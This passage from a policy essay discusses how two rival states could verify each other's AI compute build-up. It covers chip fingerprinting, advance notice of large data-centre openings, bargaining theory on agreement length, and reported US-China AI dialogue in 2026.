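| How many chips State B has bought | Chipmakers' sales, customs records | Customers and supply routes |
| Whether the chips train models or serve customers | Records from inside the site, or inspectors | Model designs and commercial secrets |
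| Whether any of the work is military | Access to contracts and software | Military secrets |

Outside evidence therefore shows most of the build-up but almost nothing about its purpose. State A needs several kinds of evidence even for the upper rows, because chip sales figures don't include smuggled chips and power records don't include sites with their own generators.

Better technology might make the checks in the lower rows less intrusive. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare a sample of these fingerprints with the owner's account of its training runs, without taking the model away. The chips would have to resist tampering, and inspectors would still need to know that they had found all the chips. Until both sides trust such a system, an agreement about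 sites and dates requires much less of them than one about how the chips are used.

### Advance notice of large sites

Most false alarms in the State A and State B example come from timing, and sharing a few dates in advance would prevent many of them. The 1986 Stockholm agreement used this method for military exercises. European states, the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada promised 42 days' notice of exercises above a certain size, generally 13,000 troops. They could still hold the exercises, but their neighbours were less likely to mistake one for preparations to invade.

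A similar notice for compute could cover any site above, say, 100,000 H100e. It would be most useful if it gave these details:

- the planned size in both chips and megawatts
- the quarter in which each phase should open
- whether a phase belongs to a project already announced
- any change of chip generation
- any delay, cancellation or early opening

State A could put the dates into its forecast, so a block that opened on schedule would need no new response. Listing the phases would keep State A from treating one four-phase campus as four separate decisions. News of an early opening would matter most, because an unexplained early start alarmed the British in 1909.

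Notice also lets State A learn from the blocks that State B doesn't announce. Suppose a harmless State B announces 90% of its blocks and a hostile one only half. With the earlier invented figures, an announced block raises the probability that State B is hostile from 0.20 to 0.22, while an unannounced block raises it to 0.71. Without notices, every block raised it to 0.33. If a hostile State B also announced 90% of its blocks, an announced block would again raise the estimate to 0.33, but State A would at least know when the capacity was coming.

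A rival would struggle to hide a block of 0.9 million H100e from the notice system, because it would draw 1.6 to 1.9 GW at the efficiency of the large sites in Inner Mongolia. The rival could avoid a per-site limit of 100,000 H100e by splitting the block among twenty smaller buildings, so the rule should count all of a project's sites together.

Private firms would have to supply most of the information. They may object that competitors could work out from an opening date when new products are coming, so governments could exchange dates privately or give only the quarter. Neither government could offer reliable notices unless its own companies had to report their plans first.

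### Why a lasting agreement can be harder to reach

Making such a scheme permanent at once can backfire, as Fearon (1998) explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Governments have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more reason to keep an agreement, because they would lose years of benefits by breaking it. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they would live with those terms for years.

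Suppose State A and State B could agree on either of two notice schemes. One is worth 6 points a year to A and 4 to B, and the other reverses those figures. Without an agreement, both get nothing. Each side waits for the other to give way, and both know that a technical breakthrough or a change of government could end the scheme, or the chance to agree on one, at any time.

In the usual solution to this kind of contest, each side concedes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. The two sides take about two and a half years to reach an agreement that would last ten years on average, and about six months to reach one that would last two. In both cases the delay uses up whatever they hoped to gain by holding out, so on average each does no better than if it had conceded on the first day.

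A short, renewable scheme is therefore easier to start but harder to enforce, since a state that expects the agreement to end soon loses less by cheating. That would be a serious problem for a limit on compute, where secret building could bring a lasting lead. It matters less for notices, because a false opening date gains a state only a few months and satellites may expose it. State A and State B could begin with two years of notices and put off any debate about limits until they had a record of each other's behaviour.

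### The American-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. At their summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November.

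The governments had not publicly settled what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. He also asked who would answer at each end. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

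*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, raises similar questions. It says the two sides should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls for a common definition of a major risk. Nobody can apply a threshold until these details are settled.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The leaders may well have meant it, but an unwritten understanding gives neither side a text to cite if they later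 disagree about what it covers.

According to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two governments had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the meeting as planned for November. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place.

The topics announced so far for the dialogue are incidents, model testing and military control, not data centres. It would still be a natural place to exchange opening dates, but it is part of a trade process that other disputes could interrupt. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its chip controls and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures. Beijing's account of the summit still promised more cooperation on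 AI.

Sceptics doubt that either government would keep a serious agreement. Those who distrust Beijing can point to the Soviet Union, which joined the convention banning biological weapons and secretly kept making them. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that much of that work took place in closed cities missing from most maps. Chinese leaders also have reasons for doubt. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and American chip rules changed days before he arrived in Shenzhen. A president also can't easily promise how private American companies will use their chips, or what his successor will do.

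Some former American officials are sceptical of ambitious agreements too. Chris McGuire, who worked at the National Security Council, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries can agree on. China is close enough behind America to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the gap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

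The sceptics have a strong case against a treaty on how each side uses its chips, because a forbidden training run can be hidden in an ordinary data centre, much as a biological laboratory can be hidden in an ordinary building. Their case against notices is much weaker, because notices restrict nothing and concern buildings that outsiders can see. McGuire himself thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials also argue safety talks give Washington useful insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

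That last argument may help persuade Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to say less. Coe and Vaynman's problem can arise in conversation as well as inspection, because a frank account of an accident also shows a rival where to attack. Sharing opening dates carries less of this risk. If China gave notice of a large site and then opened it six months early, American satellites would probably detect the change, and Washington would have a better idea of how far to trust the next notice.
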